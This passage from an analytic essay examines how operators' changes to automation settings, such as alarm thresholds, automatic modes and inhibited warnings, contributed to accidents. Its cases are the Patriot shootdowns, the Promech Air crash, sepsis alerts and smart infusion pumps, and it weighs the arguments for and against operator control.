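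Two sensible changes to a monitor's settings can together delay an alarm too long. Suppose a patient's oxygen level falls from 95% by one percentage point every ten seconds, and the ward needs an alarm within two minutes. The monitor's limit is 90% and it waits ten seconds before it sounds, so the alarm comes after 60 seconds. Because false alarms are frequent, one nurse lowers the limit to 85% and another lengthens the delay to 60 seconds. Either change alone would postpone the alarm to 110 seconds, but together they postpone it to 160.

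Conflicts are the hardest to prevent because they can occur even when both nurses remember their own change and know about the other's. Somebody still has to work out the combined effect, and a system with ten settings has 45 pairs to consider, plus combinations of three or more.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system of radars and launchers that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on its author's more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and other air defence systems as an Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorises it (level 5 on Sheridan's scale). In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it (level 6).

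When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step, and the Army came to rely on it. In 1992 Hawley tried and failed to persuade the people developing the system and its training to be more cautious.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence, the battery's radar showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards the battery. Following their rules of engagement, the Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

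A 2004 ministerial statement in Hansard, the UK Parliament's record, lists the failure of the Tornado's identification system and the broad criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles among the contributory factors. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq.

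FlightGlobal reported that the battery was also isolated because vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the region. According to the part of the inquiry's findings that appears in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, the battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and working without links to its headquarters may have made the codes harder to get. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that other Patriot batteries could also be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and that some had only a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters.

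There is no evidence that an unannounced change of setting caused the loss of the Tornado. But according to Hawley, the shootdown led batteries to put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, and this arrangement contributed to the next shootdown. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before anything fired.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
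| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if a person authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless a person stops it |

Making the launchers ready had previously been only a preparation, but under this arrangement it was also, in effect, permission to fire at anything the system had already classified as a missile to engage.

On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile near Karbala, but there was no missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the military's summary, which found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. Agreement between two batteries is weak evidence if the same interference can mislead both.

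The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired, and when the interceptors found no missile, they homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

### Whether the order caused the launch

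Of these sources, only Hawley states outright that the order led to an automatic launch. The official summary fits his account but doesn't mention automatic mode. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status and two Patriot interceptor missiles were launched". The summary also says the process violated proper procedures for obtaining launch status, but doesn't explain how.

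The Washington Post describes the same step as an order to launch two missiles, which would mean that the director had intended to fire. NBC News quotes wording that refers to a state of readiness, and a quotation is better evidence than a paraphrase. The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", though it cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

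The order therefore very likely led to the launch because the system was in automatic mode. Hawley was well placed to know, since the Army Research Laboratory asked him to examine the shootdowns and he discussed them with the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. The director's intent is less certain.

The order was only one of the causes. The standby arrangement didn't make Patriot more dangerous, since without it a battery in automatic mode would probably have fired at the false track with no order. Automatic mode was a sensible response to fast missiles, as standby was to the loss of the Tornado. But the extra check that standby added worked only if the person giving the order remembered what "ready" would do in automatic mode.

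An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this an unfair judgment made in hindsight. White's father said the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, which supports Hawley's view. US Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This made the system predictable to friendly pilots, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot down.

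### The Black Hawks and practical drift

Coordination can also fail because several groups slowly depart from the same written plan. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. Controllers aboard an AWACS radar aircraft were responsible for both flights and did not stop the attack.

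Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, explained the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000) through what he called practical drift, in which everyday practice gradually moves away from written rules. The table lists four of the practices involved.

| Local practice | Why it seemed reasonable | Setting or procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| The helicopters kept the same identification code inside the zone, where the fighters expected a different one | Their crews apparently didn't know about the second code, and the old one had caused no trouble | Setting |
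| They stayed on the radio frequency for flights on their way to the zone | It kept them in touch with the controller who was already following them | A radio setting, but the failure to hand them over was a matter of procedure |
| A controller removed the helicopters' symbol from the radar display | They seemed to have landed, and the symbol added clutter | Setting (information scope) |
| Helicopters entered the zone before fighters had checked it | Waiting for the fighters would have delayed their work | Procedure |

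The fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft ahead, got no reply to one of their electronic queries, and couldn't hear the helicopters on the radio. Correcting any one of the settings or following the written rule about who entered first might have prevented the attack. Neither the settings nor the procedures alone fully explain the accident.

In Snook's account, planners write strict rules for situations in which units depend closely on one another. These situations are rare, so on most days the rules seem to get in the way, and each unit adapts them to its own work. The adaptations cause no trouble day to day, and newcomers learn them as normal practice. When the units do depend closely on one another, each follows its own practice but assumes that the others are following the written rules.

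Long experience didn't reveal the danger because each group could see that its own practice worked, but nobody had tested the practices together. Asking each group whether its practice is safe may not be enough, since every group could honestly answer yes.

Practical drift removed several protections, but the shootdown happened because the remaining ones failed too. The fighter pilots flew past the helicopters to identify them by sight and misidentified them. The helicopters were also using the right code for a second identification system, but the fighters did not get a consistent reply from it.

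Not every friendly-fire shootdown involves a changed setting. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the Navy blamed factors such as a lack of joint training and poor cohesion across the strike group, problems that an accurate record of every setting would not have solved.

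### When changing the level helps the crew

Airline pilots routinely change automation levels, which can improve coordination. Wahl and colleagues interviewed 15 Norwegian pilots from four airlines. The pilots described choosing a level to suit the weather, the difficulty of the route, and how experienced and tired both pilots on the flight were. They considered the whole crew's capacity, not just their own workload.

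The choice of automation level affects both pilots' work. If the pilot at the controls flies manually, their colleague has to take on more of the other tasks and monitor more closely. One captain was not keen on this after working 14 or 15 hours. A first officer recalled a short winter flight in bad weather on which the crew switched on the autopilot as soon as possible so they could plan and divide up the work.

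The pilots also talked about changes before making them. One first officer said, "There is a continuous dialog about what I have planned and thought." These conversations address the problem that the drone operators and the Patriot battalion had, because the colleague learns about the change and the reason for it, and can object.

But even these crews sometimes lose track of what the automation is doing. One pilot said that on quiet flights a pilot's mind can drift, and they may then fail to announce a mode change. Another crew was surprised when their aircraft broke off an autopilot landing, and at first thought it had done so without a command. The first officer said the crew felt as if they were suddenly sitting several rows back, "becoming more like passengers than pilots".

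Social pressure can also distort the choice of automation settings. Some less experienced pilots were reluctant to fly manually because they didn't want to inconvenience the captain. Using the automation made the flight easier for the crew that day but gave these pilots less of the practice they would need if it failed.

The interviews are good evidence that crews can use automation levels to coordinate, but they don't show how often this works. Fifteen pilots from one country described their own practice, and Wahl and colleagues did not observe flights or compare crews. The pilots also have advantages that many teams lack. They sit side by side, share the same instruments and have procedures that specify who does what at each level. The tactical director of a Patriot battalion, for example, had only seconds to coordinate with crews at other sites.

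### Where human and machine decisions meet

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, try to find coordination problems at the design stage. They draw the person and the machine as separate decision loops, each of which observes, interprets, decides and acts, possibly at very different speeds. The analyst marks every point where one loop passes something to the other, lists what could go wrong there, and traces the causes and effects.

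In one hypothetical example, an AI recommends the order in which aircraft should land at an airport. If small changes in the data keep changing the recommendation, the controller may not have time to understand it. They might ignore the AI even when it is right, or accept its advice without understanding it. The team could perform badly even if each loop works reasonably well by itself.

The same instability can affect settings that a machine changes itself. Suppose the drones stop asking about detours when more than five detections are waiting. If the number keeps moving between five and six, the drones will repeatedly stop and start asking, and the operator won't know which to expect. Larwood and colleagues mention a standard remedy called hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching on and off. For example, the drones could stop asking when more than five detections are waiting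 and start again only when fewer than three are.

For the Patriot battalion, this analysis would have focused on the moment when a person readies the launchers. The designers could have asked what the machine does with that command in each mode and what the person expects it to do. However, this is easy to see after the accident. Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method with a single example and do not test whether it finds problems that other methods miss.

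*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers designers 14 rules of thumb based on a review of 120 articles. One recommendation is to display current data next to past values and emphasise departures from a baseline. For automation settings, this would mean highlighting any value that differs from the usual one and showing when it changed. The evening drone operator could then have noticed that approvals were off, even though nobody had told them.

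Jalaeian and colleagues revised the rules after eight practitioners used them to evaluate five designs, and again after 13 others each evaluated two technologies. The practitioners commented on the wording of the rules and how well they worked for evaluating designs. Their comments are useful to designers but don't show that teams coordinate better with systems that follow the rules.

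## Effects on context and competence

A screen that highlights unusual settings can show the evening drone operator that approvals are turned off, but not whether they should be. A setting that suited the afternoon may be wrong by evening, even if everyone on the team knows about it.

### How a good setting becomes a bad one

Sometimes a setting stays in place after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the day operator raised the drones' alert threshold because low sun on the floodwater was causing false detections. The glare ends at sunset, but nothing on the screen prompts anyone to lower the threshold, so the drones keep filtering out people they could now report.

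Teams also copy settings from one place to another. If a team searching a forest adopts the flood team's threshold, it is using a value chosen for open water and rooftops. Trees hide part of each person, so the software's confidence values will probably be lower and the same threshold will filter out more people. The team may still trust the threshold because it worked for another team.

A third problem is that a setting can remove the cue an operator needs to notice the mismatch. An operator who makes the drones fly too slowly can see them falling behind, but one who switches off an alarm will not hear it when the danger returns and has to discover the problem another way.

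### The Promech Air crash

All three problems contributed to the risk on a sightseeing flight in Alaska. On 25 June 2015, a Promech Air floatplane flew into a mountain near Ketchikan, killing the pilot and eight cruise-ship passengers. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2017) describes two routes back to Ketchikan, one overland that took about 25 minutes and one mostly over water that took about 30. Over water, pilots could fly beneath the clouds and land if necessary. The flight left at 12:07, behind schedule, and the passengers had to be on board their ship by 12:30.

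The pilot, who had flown tours in the region for less than two months, chose the overland route despite low cloud and rain. The route normally passes two similar mountains before turning west. He turned after the first, possibly mistaking it for the second, and flew almost straight and level towards higher ground for about 30 seconds. He pulled up sharply in the last two seconds.

The aircraft had a terrain awareness and warning system, which compared the aircraft's position and altitude with a database of the ground below and ahead. The system marked dangerous terrain in yellow and red on a map. It could also give spoken warnings such as "pull up" and display a red warning flag, but a switch let the pilot inhibit both. Investigators found the switch in the "inhibit" position, and recorded data and a passenger's photograph confirmed that it was in that position during the flight.

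Promech's pilots had an understandable reason to use this switch. The system's alert thresholds were set for a clearance of 700 feet in cruise and 500 feet in descent, but the floatplane could legally cruise over water at 500 feet. A normal tour or a water landing could therefore set off the warnings repeatedly. Several pilots told investigators that they sometimes inhibited the alerts for this reason.

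The 700-foot threshold was in effect a copied setting. Federal rules required this class of warning system on turbine-powered aircraft with six to nine passenger seats, whether they cruised high above the ground or flew low on fjord tours.

Inhibiting the warnings made sense over a sea channel in clear air but not among mountains in cloud, and they were still inhibited when the aircraft reached the mountains. The switch controlled only the sounds and flags, so the coloured map was apparently still available, but the pilot had to look at it. He could have heard a spoken warning while searching for landmarks through the rain.

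### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB named two probable causes. One was the pilot's decision to continue visual flight into cloud. The other was the company's culture of tacitly endorsing flight in hazardous weather, along with its lack of a formal safety programme and its poor control over which flights departed. The NTSB did not list the inhibited warnings as a probable cause.

However, the NTSB separately concluded that for aircraft that often fly below their warning system's design threshold, nuisance alerts and the resulting use of the inhibit switch stop the system from providing the intended protection. It recommended that the FAA find ways to reduce the nuisance alerts while keeping the protection.

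Leaving the warnings out of the probable cause is defensible. The switch setting did not cause the pilot to fly towards the mountain, and he had already passed up chances to take the water route or turn back. Investigators also could not tell whether he had inhibited the alerts himself or failed to check the switch. A warning during the last 30 seconds might have saved the flight, but a pilot who had heard the same warning on every tour might have ignored it.

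Other crashes strongly support the more general finding. When a Hageland Aviation aircraft crashed at Saint Mary's, Alaska, in 2013, data from its warning system showed that the alerts had been off for 9,277 of 12,206 operating hours, or 76%. Inhibiting them was evidently normal practice on that aircraft.

In 2016, another Hageland aircraft hit a ridge near Togiak. The NTSB (2018) found that the crew had probably inhibited the alerts and that the company gave pilots no formal guidance on inhibiting and restoring them. Inhibited alerts stayed off until somebody restored them, so pilots could unintentionally fly without this protection for long periods.

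The practice also occurred at a company that was cautious about the weather. Taquan Air, another Ketchikan operator, had adopted stricter weather limits after a fatal crash in 2007, and cancelled its tours on the day of the Promech crash. But Anchorage Daily News' *Terrain warning system in floatplane that crashed near Ketchikan was turned off* (2018) reports that one of its floatplanes hit a mountain in 2018 with the warnings inhibited. Taquan's president said the FAA did not require pilots to use the system when flying under visual rules.

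After the Togiak crash, the NTSB recommended changing the technical standard so that alerts do not stay inhibited indefinitely. This would help when a pilot forgets to turn the alerts back on, much as an expiry time helps when a plant operator forgets a shelved alarm. But if normal flying keeps triggering the alerts, pilots will probably inhibit them again each time the alerts are restored.

A better-matched threshold would directly address the nuisance alerts. According to the *SC-231 May 2019 Summary* (2020) from RTCA, which develops aviation standards, a newer version of the standard sets the en route clearance for this class of system at 500 feet instead of 700. That should remove many unnecessary alerts, though an aircraft cruising at exactly 500 feet still has no margin for a small descent or a low hill. Using both this change and an expiry time would be better than using either alone.

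### Outside the tested range

A change of setting or situation can also affect the machine's competence, even if its software stays the same. A system's tested range is the settings and conditions under which somebody has measured its performance. If the drones' software found 90% of people in tests, that figure applies to the threshold, altitude, light and kind of ground in those tests.

Suppose the tests took place in daylight at 60 metres with a threshold of 0.6, and an operator now flies at 120 metres at dusk. The software might still find 90% of people, but the tests are no longer good evidence that it will, because nobody has measured its performance in these conditions.

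Some gaps in testing matter less than others. If the software performed well at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 under the same conditions, its performance at 0.7 is easy to estimate, because raising the threshold cannot increase either hits or false alarms. Tests of high flight in daylight and low flight at dusk are a much weaker guide to high flight at dusk, where poor light and distance may combine to cause problems. Designers cannot test all 1,024 combinations of five settings with four possible values each, but they can specify which combinations they tested and warn operators when a change goes beyond them.

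Thresholds deserve particular attention because a small change in the number can greatly affect performance, as the police face-matching tests showed.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that requires prompt treatment. Many US hospitals have used a prediction model from Epic, their electronic records supplier, to identify patients at risk. The model gives each patient a score, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff.

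In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. At Michigan's threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, the model identified 33% of patients with sepsis and produced alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

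The table shows this result between two rough estimates for other thresholds. The estimates assume that scores for patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, with a d′ of about 0.5, the value Michigan's figures imply.

| Threshold | Patients with sepsis identified | Stays with an alert | Alerted patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (estimate) | 67% | 48% | 10% |
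| 6 (measured) | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| Higher (estimate) | 11% | 4% | 17% |

Doubling the share of sepsis patients identified would mean alerts for almost half of all stays. A higher threshold would produce far fewer alerts but miss nearly nine out of ten patients with sepsis. No threshold could make up for the model's weak ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it at this hospital.

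Another hospital could get quite different results at the same threshold. About 7% of the stays at Michigan involved sepsis. If the share were 2% and the model had the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about 4% of the alerts would be correct. These rates may also differ between hospitals. In a 2023 study of nine hospitals in one US network, Lyons and colleagues found that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it much better at some hospitals than at others.

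Conditions can also change within a hospital after staff have chosen a threshold. In another 2021 study, Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals as the COVID-19 pandemic began. The threshold stayed at 6, but daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, and a larger share of the remaining patients were seriously ill. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct, but staff still had to handle a workload that nobody had planned for. Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020.

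These results are now partly out of date, because Epic redesigned the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should reduce the problem of copying a model from one hospital to another, but hospitals still need to test the model again when the threshold or the mix of patients changes.

### When the automation fails

The person's competence may depend on the automation level too. Many researchers expect more automation to improve performance while it works but to leave people less able to cope when it fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder.

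In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the evidence from their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. Each study compared at least two degrees of automation (level and stage combined).

The studies used very different tasks, so the meta-analysis compared rankings instead of raw scores. For each study, it ranked the versions by degree of automation and by performance, and treated statistically insignificant differences as ties. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when there is no overall tendency either way. For example, if performance improved from the lowest of three levels to the middle but not from the middle to the highest, tau would be about 0.82.

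| Measure | Number of studies | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening in the task and what is likely to happen next. The results fit the lumberjack effect, although the workload result was not statistically significant. The individual studies varied a great deal. Of the nine with data on failures, five found worse performance at higher degrees of automation and three found no effect.

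The tradeoff looked steeper when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In six studies that crossed this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. A plausible explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the task. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six studies, which are too few to establish a precise boundary.

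In all but four of the 18 studies, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear.

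Wickens and colleagues dispute that this was a proper test. The fault was a valve that failed to close, while the computer support kept working. One would expect a working aid to help people deal with a faulty valve, but the result does not show how they would manage if the aid itself failed. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether a tradeoff existed.

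The measure of situation awareness was also weak. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings were, but as Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator may know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real effect on performance. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

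In their 2020 reply, *The Harder They Fall?*, Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion. They had argued more broadly in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so experiments on simple tasks may be a poor guide to complex systems.

The objections to the nuclear experiment are strong enough that it should not reassure anyone about failures of the automation itself. But they do not make up for the shortage of studies with real operators in the meta-analysis. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge this shortage and consider the question open for complex work. The lumberjack effect is therefore well supported for novices in the laboratory but much less certain for trained professionals.

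It is even less certain whether the effect persists, grows or changes when the public uses generative AI. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026) points out that earlier research studied trained operators doing tasks with clear limits, whereas these tools can automate all four stages of almost any task for people with no training.

### Raising the level under load

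An overloaded operator has good reason to raise the automation level. The machine can take over work that would otherwise be late, and the meta-analysis suggests that routine performance will usually improve. Whether to raise the level depends on whether this gain outweighs the operator's poorer response to the machine's mistakes.

Suppose the drone operator is too busy to approve every drop in time. When the software is right, the team handles 85% of detections correctly with approvals and 95% if the drones act unless the operator objects. When the software is wrong, the operator catches 75% of its mistakes with approvals but only 40% without them. If p is the share of detections that the software gets wrong, the higher level gives more correct results when

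0.95(1 − p) + 0.40p > 0.85(1 − p) + 0.75p

This is true when p is below about 0.22. Removing approvals raises the share of correct results from 84% to about 90% if the software is wrong 10% of the time, but lowers it from 82% to about 79% if the software is wrong 30% of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a wrong drop could harm someone, the software would have to be more reliable to justify the higher level.

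Workload and machine errors may rise together. A storm brings more calls for help, but also rain on the cameras, debris in the water and other conditions that may be outside the tested range. The operator then feels the strongest pressure to delegate just as the software becomes less reliable. An error rate measured on ordinary days would make the higher automation level look safer than it is.

The operator can often get help without giving up the decision. They might let the software sort detections, remove duplicates and show the most urgent first, while still approving each drop. If the meta-analysis is right about the boundary between analysis and action, this should preserve more of the operator's ability to step in. It is a sensible first step, though it may not save enough time in an extreme emergency.

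An operator who raises the automation level for ten minutes may also cope better with a failure than the meta-analysis suggests. They have just been doing the task themselves and know why they delegated it, while participants in the experiments generally worked at a level assigned to them. This advantage will probably fade if the higher level becomes permanent. Returning to the lower level when the rush ends gives the operator practice and a chance to check whether the software still makes good decisions.

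### When the records no longer fit the system

Teams can learn about a system's competence from its past performance only if they know which settings produced that performance. Suppose a drone team tests its software with 100 dummies each month. In June the drones find 90. On 1 July the vendor installs an update, and a supervisor raises the alert threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 without recording the change. The drones then find only 50.

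The team blames the update and goes back to the old software, but the August result is just as poor. The team may then replace the cameras or retrain the operators while the threshold stays at 0.8. The average success rate for June and July is 70%, which is not the rate at either setting. If somebody later restores the threshold to 0.6, the team may credit the new cameras for the improvement.

Unrecorded changes to settings can also make a dangerous period look safe. If a pilot inhibits terrain warnings, the record will show no alerts even if the aircraft repeatedly flew too close to the ground. Someone who takes that record as evidence of safe flying would have even less reason to restore the warnings.

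Investigators learned the position of Promech's switch partly by luck. The aircraft had no crash-resistant flight recorder and was not required to have one. The NTSB recovered the information from the cockpit displays and the passenger's camera, which were not designed to survive a crash. If the impact had destroyed them, investigators might have wondered why a working warning system had failed to alert the pilot.

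Recording settings during ordinary work would help teams find such problems sooner. After the Togiak crash, the NTSB again argued for flight data monitoring, in which companies analyse data from routine flights to identify unsafe trends. Hageland could have used such monitoring to discover that one of its aircraft was flying with terrain warnings off three-quarters of the time, years before investigators learned this from the wreckage.

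## The case for and against operator control

From records of routine flights, an airline can learn that its pilots keep inhibiting terrain warnings. It then has to decide whether to leave the switch in their hands. The argument for leaving a setting to the operator has four premises:

1. The right setting depends on local facts, such as the weather, the patient or the workload.
2. Operators learn these facts before anyone else.
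3. Operators can turn what they know into a good setting.
4. The effects of the setting stay within what the operator can see and answer for.

If all four hold, nobody is better placed to choose. If one fails, the best alternative depends on which one it is.

### Whether the right setting depends on local facts

Evidence from hospital monitors supports this premise well. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review of intensive care, describes a study in which adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15% removed up to 43% of the alarms that needed no action. The best alert threshold also depends on how often problems occur and how serious the consequences of errors are, both of which vary with place and time.

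Some limits should be the same everywhere. Ten times the maximum dose is wrong for any newborn, and flying level towards a mountain in cloud is dangerous on any route. Even where local conditions matter, a good default may be close enough, since a small error in a threshold makes performance only slightly worse. Local conditions are therefore a reason to let operators adjust a setting, but not a reason to remove all limits.

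### Whether operators know first

A nurse knows that a patient has just climbed out of bed, and a drone operator can see the sun glaring on the water. A manager elsewhere would rarely get this information in time to use it.

However, operators are not always the first to learn the relevant facts. They hear about false alarms much sooner than about misses, which tempts them to set thresholds too high. Laboratory tests, rather than their forces' own searches, showed British police chiefs how biased their face-matching software was. The machine may also detect something before the operator does, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

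### Whether operators choose well

Some experiments are encouraging for operator control. People did almost as well with a warning threshold they set themselves as with the optimal one, and drone operators sometimes benefited from choosing their drones' goals.

Most of the evidence is less favourable to operator control. Students who set thresholds gave too little weight to costs. Tatasciore and colleagues found that letting people choose how much of a machine's reasoning to see did not help them use its advice more accurately.

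The choice may also reflect the operator's personality more than the task. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise US Air Force simulator experiments in which one person supervised several drones. In one experiment, highly extraverted participants chose a level of automation at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants chose a level at which it needed their consent. Some of these people chose badly, unless extraverts need a different kind of help.

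Other operators never adjust the setting. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, note that nurses may not tailor alarm limits to their patients because of competing demands and alarm fatigue. Nurses who most need better limits may therefore lack the time to set them.

This premise is the weakest of the four, at least for novices. Professionals who see the results of their choices might do better, but few experiments have tested them.

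### Whether the effects stay contained

An adjustment has limited effects when a nurse widens one patient's alarm limit for one shift and stays nearby, but at Guam the restricted warnings affected a controller who had no part in the change.

A setting can also interfere with the operator's work. In two of the Air Force experiments, participants assigned new jobs to drones and then planned their routes. Software helped with each task at a low or high level of automation. Participants did better when the two levels were similar. When the levels differed, they were more likely to act on a false belief about how the automation was set up. An overloaded operator who raises the level for one task may therefore do worse at the next.

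Two settings can interact in ways that are hard to foresee. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that lowering the limit for slow-heartbeat alarms from 40 to 35 beats per minute would remove at most 8% of them, and that a ten-second delay would remove at most 55%, but that both together could remove 97%. A nurse who made one change without knowing about the other would expect far more alarms than the ward would get.

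Operator control is much easier to defend for a brief change to a single case, when the operator will see the results before the shift ends, than for a lasting change to a threshold that other people rely on.

### Locked settings

An organisation can lock a setting so that only engineers or managers can change it. This protects against poor choices by operators and against changes that surprise their colleagues. But the organisation gives up the operator's local knowledge and will react slowly when conditions change.

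Locking a setting keeps it from drifting, but conditions can still change, as the surge in sepsis alerts during the pandemic showed. A lock also keeps a badly chosen value in place.

People under pressure find ways around locked settings. Good evidence comes from infusion pumps, which deliver a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse programs. "Smart" pumps check the dose against a library of limits that the hospital has set for each drug, but nurses can bypass the library by using basic mode.

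In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) examined over 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit in Cincinnati. Nurses used basic mode for 13% of them, partly because the library offered only a few of the many fluids the unit used. Some nurses also programmed two to four times the intended rate to fill the tubing in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour, because patients urgently needed the drug.

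These nurses were trying to do their jobs with a system that did not fit their work. But a pump in basic mode no longer checks the dose, so a limit strict enough to make nurses switch to that mode can leave a patient with less protection than a looser limit would.

Making workarounds visible may help more than tightening restrictions on settings. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (2023), a review, describes six intensive care units where pharmacists and nurses could see in real time which infusions were bypassing the drug library. All infusions in these units used the library, while other departments bypassed it 34% of the time. Because intensive care differs from other departments, the real-time reporting may explain only part of this gap.

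Locks are best suited to settings whose correct value varies little and where a wrong value could kill someone. Operators still need an approved way to request an exception, because without one they will probably find a way around the lock.

### Bounded ranges

A bounded range lets the operator choose a setting but restricts how far it can go. Smart pumps have soft limits, which a nurse can override by confirming the dose, and hard limits, which require the nurse to reprogram the pump or stop using its drug library.

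*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps gave a warning, which nurses could override, when a rate change was unusually large.

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions using the library | Average override rate | Alerts counted as leading to reprogramming |
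|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Override not possible | 289,650 |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 80,647 |
| Large rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 55,601 |

Hard limits produced only about one in thirteen alerts but 68% of the reprogramming. This comparison overstates their effect, because Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit stop as reprogramming, even if the nurse then switched to basic mode. About 4% of all infusions ran in basic mode.

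The override rates do not show that nurses were careless, because many alerts occur when a nurse raises a dose step by step, as planned, and the data do not include the reasons for overrides. Still, nurses changed the program after only about one in 16 soft-limit alerts, which makes these alerts easy to dismiss by habit. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises a study in which clinicians overrode most alerts even for high-alert medications, the drugs most likely to cause serious harm if misused.

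The Cincinnati unit's records are stronger evidence for hard limits. Over three years, these limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some at up to 29 times that dose. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of the attempts and found that 15 were true discrepancies, while five were probably attempts to fill the tubing quickly. Nurses might have noticed some of the errors, but one such overdose could kill a newborn, so 160 interruptions in three years seem well justified.

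Soft limits were also useful there. Nurses overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum, but they cancelled or reprogrammed 2,093 infusions after the other alerts.

Bounds on a setting limit the damage from a bad choice while still letting operators use most of their local knowledge. An operator can override a soft limit with a quick confirmation, but a hard limit can seriously delay treatment for the rare patient who needs an extreme dose. Bounds do not help anyone choose well within the range, and someone still has to set them.

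That decision needs regular review. The Cincinnati unit's medication team met monthly and updated the library four or five times a year, which let the team use nurses' experience to revise the limits. AHRQ PSNet's *Intravenous smart pump drug library compliance* summarises a study of 44 hospitals in which nurses used the library more where it had more profiles (sets of limits for particular units or patients). This is only an association, but it fits the idea that people bypass limits that do not suit their work.

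Frequent use of a drug library does not prove that its limits are good. Hospitals that used the library for at least 95% of infusions did not have significantly lower override rates than the others. Souza and colleagues work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and their data come from a single pump platform.

### Shared authority

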